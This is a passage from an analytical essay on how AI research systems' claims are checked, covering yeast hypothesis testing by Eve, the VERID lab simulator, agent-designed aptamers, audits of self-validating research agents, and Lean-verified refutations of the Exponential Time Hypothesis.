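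The system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, many of them about strains that lack a single gene. A program searches the database for patterns and writes each one as a logical rule. One rule picks out cells that resist lithium poorly in a growth medium with a certain amount of lithium chloride. The system then uses a statistical model to find links between these rules and amino acid levels that another laboratory had measured in 4,678 strains. The model linked poor lithium resistance to low levels of the amino acid arginine, so the system predicted that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium. It generated 1,933 such hypotheses, covering 16 amino acids.

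Language models design the experiment. GPT-4o drafts several plans, a second agent picks the best, and a third translates it into a format the laboratory machines can use. Software checks the translation against the hypothesis and can trigger up to three new attempts. The system also chooses a negative control, another amino acid for which the statistical model found no link.

Robots then prepare small yeast cultures with and without the stressor (lithium, in the example) and the amino acid. The cultures grow for 20 hours while an instrument tracks how cloudy they become, and a mass spectrometer afterwards measures what the cells contain. If $A$ is the area under the growth curve, the main part of the analysis fits

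$$\log A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 c + \beta_3\,sc,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the stressor is present and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the concentration of the amino acid. A further term covers the control. The hypothesis concerns $\beta_3$, which measures how much more, or less, the amino acid matters to stressed cells than to unstressed ones.

In the caffeine experiment, arginine alone reduced growth by 2.5 percent per millimolar and caffeine alone by 53.4 percent. Together they reduced it by a further 19.0 percent per millimolar, or about 65 percent at 5 millimolar ($1 - 0.81^5$). The control, alanine, reduced growth by 31.6 percent at that dose.

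### Nine hypotheses about yeast

Brunnsåker and colleagues assessed nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had. In the table, "resistance" means how well the yeast grows despite the stressor.

| Compound added | Stressor | Did it build up in the cells? | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Different from control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Yes | Lower | Lower | Yes |
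| Glutamate | Spermine | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Unclear | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Unclear | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Yes | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Yes | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Yes | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | No, it fell | Higher | Higher | Yes |
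| Proline | Formic acid | Unclear | Lower | No clear change | No |

Three predictions about resistance were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and in three cases there was no clear change. Only the caffeine hypothesis passed every check.

The third column helps separate false hypotheses from failed experiments. Under each hypothesis, adding a compound raises its level inside the cells, and the higher level then changes resistance. Arginine built up in the lithium experiment but gave no protection, so that hypothesis was fairly tested and looks false. Proline did not clearly build up in the formic acid experiment, so the lack of an effect is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and Brunnsåker and colleagues only lowered its priority. With spermine, the yeast responded as predicted although its glutamate level had not risen, which suggests that some other substance caused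 the effect. The glutamine result is uncertain because the paper's table shows glutamine building up in the cells, while its text describes the increase as not significant.

The system was better at finding interactions than at predicting their direction. Five of the seven first-round experiments showed a clear effect, but only two of those five effects were in the predicted direction, which is about what guessing would achieve. One likely reason is that the hypotheses came from correlations across mutant strains. A strain may have little arginine and poor lithium resistance because its missing gene affects both, in which case extra arginine will not improve its resistance.

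All seven first-round controls also significantly changed the growth of stressed cells, although the system had chosen them because its model showed no link. Amino acids apparently affect stressed yeast quite often, so finding one that does is weak support for the system's reasoning for choosing it.

Eve's second round followed up on the formic acid experiment, in which glutamate had done the opposite of what the system predicted. The system modelled growth from the contents of the stressed cells and ranked the substances by how well they predicted it. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock, and put a new hypothesis through the same process. Aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by 7 percent per millimolar.

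Brunnsåker and colleagues say this confirmed the hypothesis. The prediction about growth was correct, but the level of aminoadipate inside the cells fell when it should have risen, so the explanation is in doubt. Both substances are also highly toxic on their own, which makes their combined effect hard to interpret. Still, the result of one experiment had determined the next, which could have failed. The system stored every outcome, including the failures, in a database that it can search before running a new test, and this let it assess the ninth hypothesis without another experiment. Unlike Adam, it did not revise probabilities for competing hypotheses.

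People set the scope of the research, prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates, carried files between machines that had no network connection, and reviewed each plan for safety. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), King says that human scientists remain essential for choosing priorities and judging the wider significance of results. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong when a hypothesis combined several conditions, and a current model might not.

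### VERID's digital copy of the bench

Eve checks whether a compound reached the inside of a cell, but an experiment can also fail because a robot did not deliver what the software specified. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the conditions a system commands, the conditions that occur, and the conditions its instruments observe. A system that learns only from one final score cannot distinguish a flawed hypothesis from a faulty pipette when the score is low.

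Google's VERID software addresses this problem. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe it as a layer between an AI agent and a liquid-handling robot. VERID keeps a digital copy of the bench, including the position of every object, the contents and liquid height of every well, and the number of unused pipette tips. The agent can query this copy instead of working out the state of the bench from camera images.

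The agent writes its protocol in blocks, such as one series of dilutions. Before the robot runs a block, VERID runs it on a copy of the digital bench. This can reveal that a plate still has its lid on, that a well is empty or would overflow, or that two parts would collide. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips.

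VERID also records the state of the digital bench before, during and after each block. It films the bench from above and the pipetting from the side, and links each line of the protocol to the robot's commands and the matching video. The simulation gate can stop impossible actions, but when a possible action goes wrong, these records are more useful for finding out why.

Delley and colleagues tested this with food colouring and water. In the first test, the agent had to halve the concentration of each dye 11 times in a row. Measurements showed that most of the dyes were diluted by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 at each step. At a factor of 1.45, the last well would be about 60 times weaker than the first, instead of 2,048 times. In a drug test, an error like that would make the drug appear to take effect at the wrong dose.

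The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the side-view video and found that the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled, and that some were blocked because they were pressed against the floor. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99. The original protocol had passed in simulation because the simulation tracks volumes and positions but doesn't model how a dense liquid settles.

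In the second test, the agent found the fault on its own. Channel 8, one of the robot's eight channels, seemed to deliver 28 to 47 percent too little dye. It had not been used in the mixing because of the short trough. The agent tested all eight channels with dry tips and got even results. It then repeated the mixing with channel 1 left out instead, and the shortfall moved to channel 1. Channel 8 had therefore been delivering the correct amount. The other seven channels had dye clinging to the inside of their tips, which added about 41 percent to each delivery, so a correct channel looked 29 percent low ($1/1.41 \approx 0.71$).

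Repeating the original procedure would have given the same misleading result, and a majority vote among the channels would have marked the only accurate one as faulty. Swapping the idle channel worked because each explanation predicted a different result, as was also true when Wood removed the prism from the N-ray apparatus.

In a third test, agents had to identify unknown mixtures of two dyes from camera images, and a score of zero was perfect. One agent's score worsened from 247 to 307 over four cycles, but it worked out from its own data that strong dye was saturating the camera and that very small volumes were unreliable. An agent that inherited its notes scored 58 on the next challenge. With another pair of agents, limited to one cycle each, the score worsened from 142 to 162 despite the notes. With so few runs, luck could explain part of these differences.

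### The myoglobin screen

In a separate Google study, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) tested experimental feedback by asking agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a particular protein. The targets were thrombin, a blood-clotting protein with several known aptamers, and myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural groove for DNA.

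Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented the company's laboratory agents in October 2026. 张 (2026), in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes VERID and the myoglobin work as a single loop on a liquid-handling robot. In the aptamer study, however, people did the bench work, while the agents analysed the results and designed the next round.

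Each round tested roughly a thousand sequences together. The researchers mixed the DNA with magnetic beads coated in the target protein, washed away whatever did not stick, and sequenced the rest. A strand's enrichment is

$$L = \log_2\frac{\text{its share of the DNA after washing}}{\text{its share before}},$$

so a strand whose share doubles has $L = 1$. But a strand can also stick to the bead itself. The researchers therefore ran the same DNA over bare beads, fitted a line that predicts enrichment on the protein beads from enrichment on the bare ones, and looked for strands well above the line:

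$$\text{excess} = L_{\text{protein}} - (a + b\,L_{\text{bare}}).$$

The table shows how much this control changes the results. The uncorrected rows cover the whole pool, and the corrected rows cover new designs for that target.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin, at least doubled, uncorrected | 6.5% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Myoglobin, bound after correction | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |
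| Thrombin, at least doubled, uncorrected | 0.3% | 53.1% | 80.7% |
| Thrombin, bound after correction | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |

Many of the early myoglobin designs were G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine. They had seemed promising in the first round, so the agents kept them as the majority of the second pool. The share of designs enriched at least twofold nearly doubled, which would have looked like progress without a control.

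The controls showed that the DNA was mostly not recognising myoglobin. Bare beads accounted for 63.5 percent of the variation in enrichment. The researchers had also exposed each protein to strands designed for other targets. These made up 72 of the 89 strands that bound myoglobin in this comparison, and they bound it more often than strands designed for myoglobin did (13.9 against 9.3 percent). Nearly all the strands that bound the wrong protein were G-quadruplexes, which carry a strong negative charge and stick to many surfaces.

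An analysis agent worked this out from the raw sequence counts without a human suggesting it. For the third round, the agents cut the most exposed kind of G-quadruplex to about 1 percent of the myoglobin designs and moved 72 percent of the designs to other folds. Those folds produced 180 of the 184 hits. One of them, a pair of interlocking loops called a pseudoknot, bound in 37 of 46 cases.

The agent also noticed that, for thrombin, the bare-bead correction would have raised the scores of the stickiest strands instead of lowering them, because it subtracted a fitted line whose slope $b$ was negative. It proposed comparing the two enrichments directly. The human researchers calculated the published hit rates separately, using one method for all rounds, so these figures do not depend on the agents' scripts.

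The first thrombin round failed more because of a flaw in the experiment than because the hypotheses were false. Every strand needs fixed end pieces so that the researchers can copy and sequence it, and these had paired with the part meant to bind thrombin. The agents protected the binding part with a stiff stem. In the third round, all 25 designs built around known thrombin aptamers bound. The researchers also sequenced the DNA before each test, which showed whether a missing strand had failed to bind or had never been made properly. Of the strands with no reads, 96 percent could fold back on themselves, which blocks their synthesis.

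Four published thrombin aptamers bound as expected, which showed that the thrombin test worked. None of the four published myoglobin aptamers bound, so a negative result for myoglobin is harder to interpret. To confirm some of the positive results, the researchers made eight thrombin strands individually, and six bound. The four strongest binders all derived from known aptamers. The researchers did not test any myoglobin strand this way, or check whether the myoglobin binders could distinguish myoglobin from close relatives such as haemoglobin.

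Cutts and colleagues report that specificity for myoglobin fell from 75.0 to 19.1 percent and then recovered to 72.4 percent. The agents had designed 17 of the 89 binders in the second round for myoglobin, which gives the 19.1 percent. This measure depends on the mix of designs in the pool. Designs that ignored their target would have scored about 26 percent in the second round and about half in the third, when myoglobin designs made up a much larger share of the pool. The change in the pool therefore explains part of the recovery, but not all of it.

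The study also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the agents' reasoning. Co-Scientist designed the first round and a more specialised set of agents designed the later ones, so the tools changed along with the data. The study had no comparison group without feedback and did not test a simpler search algorithm with the same budget.

The evidence that the laboratory was necessary is better. Boltz-2, a program that predicts how molecules fit together, was no better than chance at picking out the myoglobin binders. None of the 25 designs in its most confident group bound, although about five would have bound at the pool's average rate. A system that ranked its designs with Boltz-2 and never tested them could not have discovered this.

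### What a round costs

An aptamer round took about ten days and cost $1 to $3 per candidate, which covers DNA synthesis and reagents but not salaries, equipment or computing. Aptamers are unusually cheap to test because the DNA from the supplier is itself the molecule being tested. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round of protein design takes three to six weeks because cells have to produce each protein first.

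Eve's yeast needs 20 hours to grow, and preparation and mass spectrometry take more time. Brunnsåker and colleagues call the experiments costly but do not give a price. Delley and colleagues do not give a price for VERID's tests either, but the food colouring they use costs very little. When communication failed during work on the last of four dyes, VERID's agent used the stored state of the bench to continue from there without repeating the first three.

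The cost of a whole project also depends on how well the agent chooses its next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. The marking follows each laboratory's actual decision, so an agent could lose points for an equally good alternative.

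## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, somebody found the error by checking the apparatus, the raw data or the code instead of relying on the written claim. The cases differ in who checked and when. The table's "Gate?" column covers gates set by a venue as well as those inside a system. "Independent" means independent of whoever or whatever made the claim.

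| Case | Claim | Check | Gate? | Independent? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | A new kind of ray exists | Wood's secret changes to the apparatus | No | Yes | Observers wrong about the prism 3 times out of 3 |
| Polywater | Water has a second liquid form | Chemical analysis, clean glassware | No | Yes | No rate |
| Beta amyloid | The protein injures muscle | Biopsy studies | No | Partly | 94% of citations to data went to supportive papers |
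| AI research ideas | AI ideas beat human ones | Researchers carried out 43 ideas | No | Yes | AI ideas' overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 |
| Co-Scientist | Eight drugs kill leukaemia cells | Cell tests | No, they followed the tournament | Yes | 4 of 8 failed |
| Claude's enzyme search | A viral DNA system is new | Sequence data, one infection test | No | Partly | No rate |
| The AI Scientist | Three papers merit a workshop place | Human reviewers | For the workshop, not the system | Yes | 1 of 3 scored high enough, with faulty code |
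| Nine research agents | 135 papers match their experiments | A model read the code and logs | No | Partly | 114 of 135 failed |
| Agents4Science | 253 papers merit acceptance | AI reviewers, then experts for 79 | Yes | Partly | Unknown, as no expert read the other 174 |
| AgentRxiv | A prompting method scores 78.2% | The developers checked code and output | No | Partly | No rate |
| AI review at AAAI-26 | The reviewer finds serious errors | 783 planted errors | No | Partly | 36% missed |
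| Robin | Candidate drugs help eye cells | Cell assay | Yes | Assay yes, first analysis no | 13 of 15 or 18 of 20 failed |
| Kosmos | 102 statements are accurate | Scientists' own analyses and searches | No | Yes | 21 of 102 judged inaccurate |
| A-Lab | 40 target compounds made | X-ray scans read by its own software | Yes | No | 4 of 40 inconclusive, far more by critics' standards |
| Eve | Nine predictions about yeast growth | Growth tests with controls | Yes | Yes | 6 of 9 not borne out |
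| Aptamers, round 3 | 549 designs bind myoglobin | Binding tests with bare beads | Yes | Yes | 365 of 549 did not bind |

The numbers in the last column measure different things. Robin's failures are drugs that the assay ruled out, a sign that the check worked. Kosmos's 21 inaccurate statements had already reached a finished report. At AAAI, the reviewer missed 36 percent of the known mistakes.

Suppose a share $f$ of candidates are wrong, and a check lets through a share $m$ of the wrong ones and $s$ of the sound ones. The share of wrong results among those that pass is then

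$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)s}.$$

Robin's figure is an estimate of $f$, the AAAI figure of $m$, and the Kosmos figure of the whole expression. None of these can be calculated from just one of the others. For example, if a reviewer misses 36 percent of faulty papers and passes every sound one, 4 percent of the papers it passes will be faulty when a tenth of submissions are, and 26 percent when half are. The three published figures average about 48 percent, but that average doesn't measure the performance of any system or the rate of any kind of error.

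A single case can have two rates, as the A-Lab does under its team's and its critics' definitions of success. The rate at which wrong conclusions get through can therefore be stated only for a particular system, kind of claim and definition of "wrong".

Having a laboratory did not guarantee a reliable result, as the A-Lab shows, and the Kosmos evaluators caught errors without doing any new experiments.

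### An audit of 21 research systems

Wang and colleagues examined how systems are built instead of counting their errors. In May 2026 they surveyed more than 100 papers and code repositories and picked 21 systems with enough public documentation to show how each one selects results, validates them and determines when to stop. They looked for three internal substitutes for scientific closure, which they call "collapses": a single number that determines which results are kept (objective collapse), judges that are all inside the system (validation collapse), and a score or manuscript as the end point (acceptance collapse).

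They coded a collapse as *strong* if internal signals alone governed the decision. They coded it as *weak* if the developers had added something that helped but did not bind the system, such as a review by another company's model, a citation check, or contact with outsiders after the run. They coded it as *mitigated* only if the system could not treat a result as valid without an operation outside itself.

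| Collapse | Strong | Weak | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 17 (81.0%) | 4 (19.0%) | 0 |
| Validation | 15 (71.4%) | 6 (28.6%) | 0 |
| Acceptance | 19 (90.5%) | 2 (9.5%) | 0 |

Twelve of the 21 systems had all three collapses in strong form. Developers had done most about validation and least about acceptance.

Four systems outside the audit pool had at least one mitigated label. In one, a language model formalised a result in plasma physics while Lean checked the proof and a mathematician supervised. Latent-Y and Robin qualified through their laboratory tests. CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, requires an expert to sign off at critical points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the collapses come from a design choice and that automation doesn't make them unavoidable.

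This position paper devises its own categories and applies them to support its argument. It states that the percentages are not estimates for all research software, that the labels are coarse, and that finding the collapses together does not prove that one causes another.

The choice of pool also affects the result. The audited pool excluded four systems with built-in laboratories or expert approval, which were kept for contrast. This helps explain why no audited system earned a mitigated label. If the pool had included them and all four counted as mitigated on validation, the strong share would have been 15 of 25, or 60 percent.

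Some labels are debatable too. The audit codes AIDE, a coding agent that improves its programs against measures such as competition leaderboards, as strong on validation. Yet the paper treats ERA, which searches for programs that score well on public leaderboards, as having a real external check. The audit also credits the workshop trial to its entry for The AI Scientist, although version 2 wrote the workshop papers, and codes version 2 as strong throughout. Swapping those two entries would not change the totals. The audit is good evidence that few of these systems must pass an outside check before continuing, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

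### What review and experiment each add

An example with invented rates shows why it matters what kind of check a system uses. Suppose that 10 percent of an AI system's hypotheses are true. A text review passes 80 percent of the true ones and 50 percent of the false ones, and those that pass go to the laboratory. A good experiment then passes 80 percent of the true hypotheses and 5 percent of the false ones. If the experiment has poor controls or shares errors with the review, it passes 30 percent of the false ones.

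| Starting with 1,000 hypotheses | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After text review | 80 | 450 | 15% |
| After review and a good experiment | 64 | 22.5 | 74% |
| After review and a poor experiment | 64 | 135 | 32% |

The text review helps only a little because false hypotheses are so common at the start. Half of the 900 false hypotheses is still far more than 80 percent of the 100 true ones. The poor experiment finds as many true hypotheses as the good one, so a laboratory that counted only its successes would not notice the difference.

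The same calculation is simpler with odds, the ratio of true to false. Each independent check multiplies the odds by the rate at which it passes true hypotheses divided by the rate at which it passes false ones:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.5} \times \frac{0.8}{0.05} \approx 2.84,$$

which is the 74 percent in the table. The text review multiplies the odds by 1.6 and the good experiment by 16. A second, fully independent text review would raise the share of true hypotheses from 15 to 22 percent. It would take about six such reviews to match one good experiment, and together they would throw away about three quarters of the true hypotheses. If the second reviewer simply repeated the first one's verdicts, the share would stay at 15 percent.

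Text review is still useful. If the laboratory can run only 100 experiments and picks hypotheses at random, about 10 will be true and it will confirm 8 of them. If it picks from those that passed the text review, about 15 will be true and it will confirm 12. The same laboratory time then yields 50% more true findings and slightly fewer false ones.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on prices. Let a review cost $c$ and an experiment cost $E$. Without review, 1,000 experiments yield 80 true findings. With it, 1,000 reviews and 530 experiments yield 64. The review lowers the cost of each true finding if

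$$\frac{1000c + 530E}{64} < \frac{1000E}{80}, \qquad \text{that is, if } c < 0.27E.$$

Researchers in the Stanford study spent 103 hours carrying out an idea, so a review costing a few dollars easily meets this condition. Testing an aptamer costs only one to three dollars, so it might be better to skip the review and test them all.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer is better than chance at recognising true hypotheses. Boltz-2 did no better than chance when it ranked the myoglobin designs, and the AI ideas that the Stanford reviewers found most exciting tended to become less exciting papers. To find out whether its own reviewer beats chance, a laboratory has to test a random sample of the rejected hypotheses experimentally.

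### When a proof can replace the laboratory

Zitnik and co-authors point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, but in biology each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. The clearest recent mathematical example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes up to $2^n$ attempts, a number that doubles with each extra switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, so no method avoids exponential growth.

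OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-written refutations on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

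where $m$ is the number of conditions. The first factor grows slowly enough to ignore here. In the exponent, $n$ is multiplied by $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. For any constant $c$, the algorithm therefore eventually beats $2^{cn}$, and the hypothesis is false.

Neither a laboratory experiment nor running the program could have tested this claim. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore has no advantage over exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer. Only a proof could establish the claim, and both companies supplied one that Lean had checked.

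That still leaves people several jobs, the most important of which is to make sure that the formal statement means what readers think it means. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates the danger with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement measured the difference between a sum and its target with subtraction that stops at zero. In that arithmetic, 6 minus 20 is 0, so 3 + 3 counted as reaching 20 and every other even target from 6 upwards. The proof's logic was valid, and all six kernel checks, which independently verify the logic, accepted it, but the theorem was trivial.

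Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a reader could check it. However, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI models had compared the Lean version with the printed one. If the models shared a misreading, this comparison could miss it. Novaknown also reports that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher using Claude, reported in early November that he had closed this gap, although some connecting steps were still in prose.

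A label such as "checked in Lean" can also cover less than a reader assumes. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Three papers, none with Lean code, have been retracted over a sign error.

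The written argument has to be checked separately from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but someone who learns the method from the paper may learn a faulty argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out a specialist working out what one short theorem means.

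The Navier–Stokes result also shows where proof cannot replace experiment. A theorem can establish how solutions of the equations behave, but finding out whether a real fluid still obeys the equations under those conditions requires measurement.

Finally, people may learn nothing from a checked proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, and then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue more generally that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. They say this takes human attention, and that 722 dense manuscripts use up attention faster than anyone can supply it. They call the manuscripts' release "industrial pollution".

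DeMillo and Lipton's complaint is reasonable for the hundreds of papers that few people will read, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a poor example because mathematicians gave their attention to the result that mattered most. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs written for simplicity, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation available a month later. Their complaint also concerns understanding more than truth, and a theorem can be safe to rely on before many people understand it.

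### The price of better checks

Every gate stops some true results along with the false ones, and a slow gate delays every result waiting to pass it. In the example, the text review discards a fifth of the true hypotheses. These losses and delays are a good reason to follow Wang and colleagues in reserving binding checks for the claims that later work will rest on.

Leaving the decision to the research agent is risky. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents often completed the work without revising their beliefs when the evidence contradicted them. There is still little direct evidence that gates improve the final results. Yao and colleagues say that their case studies of BLAZE, which has such gates, do not establish a general gain in reliability. They have preregistered a trial with 50 students to test the narrower question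 of whether AI feedback helps people spot major problems in research without raising more false concerns.

Formal proof is a very strict check, and it can take a surprising amount of work. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of the published argument, yet proving it in Lean was very complicated. AI is quickly reducing this work. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a result he had used as an example of something hard to formalise.

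Blind controls can take very little effort. Wood needed only a trip to Nancy and some sleight of hand. In a busy laboratory, though, each control takes a place that could have gone to another candidate. Suppose that controls use half of the 100 places in the worked example and lower the pass rate for false hypotheses from 30 to 5 percent. Without controls, the laboratory reports about 12 true findings and 25 false ones. With controls, it reports 6 true and 2 false. Skipping the controls makes sense only if the value of a true finding is almost four times the harm done by a false one. That could be so in a first search for drug candidates, when a second test will follow anyway, but it is unlikely for a result that a system will store as fact.

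Trace logs take little effort to produce, since an AI scientist system's software creates them as it runs. Reading them and investigating false alarms takes more work, and Luo and colleagues' auditor still raised false alarms often. Logs may also contain unpublished data or private prompts, so a venue would need confidential access to them. Still, the benefit of checking more than the manuscript can be large. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write 117 computer science papers. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as an average ICLR 2025 submission. Scores dropped sharply once the reviewers could inspect the files behind the papers, and none of the 117 met the standard of a leading venue.

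Wang and colleagues go further, proposing that systems publish a "claim package" that links each claim to its evidence, failures and known limits. They also propose recording who or what validated each claim, how independent that validator was, and whether its verdict changed what the system did next. Such a record would take little effort to keep and would make it harder to present a model's approval of its own work as outside confirmation.

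Adding a reviewer from a different model family is among the cheapest improvements, often costing only a few dollars, though someone has to sort through the extra comments. The gain is smaller when the models make the same errors, and in the worked example, even with fully independent errors, the share of true hypotheses rose only to 22 percent. Venues should therefore use a second model to find more faults, but should not count its approval as a replication.

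Replication need not double the number of experiments, because only positive results require it. In the worked example, about 87 hypotheses pass the good experiment, so repeating it independently on those adds 16 percent to the original 530 experiments. This raises the share of positive results that are true from 74 to 98 percent, although about 13 true hypotheses fail the second test.

Repeating a poor experiment can be worse than not repeating it. If all 135 false findings pass again because of the same fault, while a fifth of the true ones fail by chance, the share of true findings drops from 32 to 27 percent. A well-controlled replication would instead raise the share from 32 to 88 percent. The second laboratory should therefore change whatever is most likely to have caused an error in the first, such as the glassware, the reagent or the software that reads the instrument.
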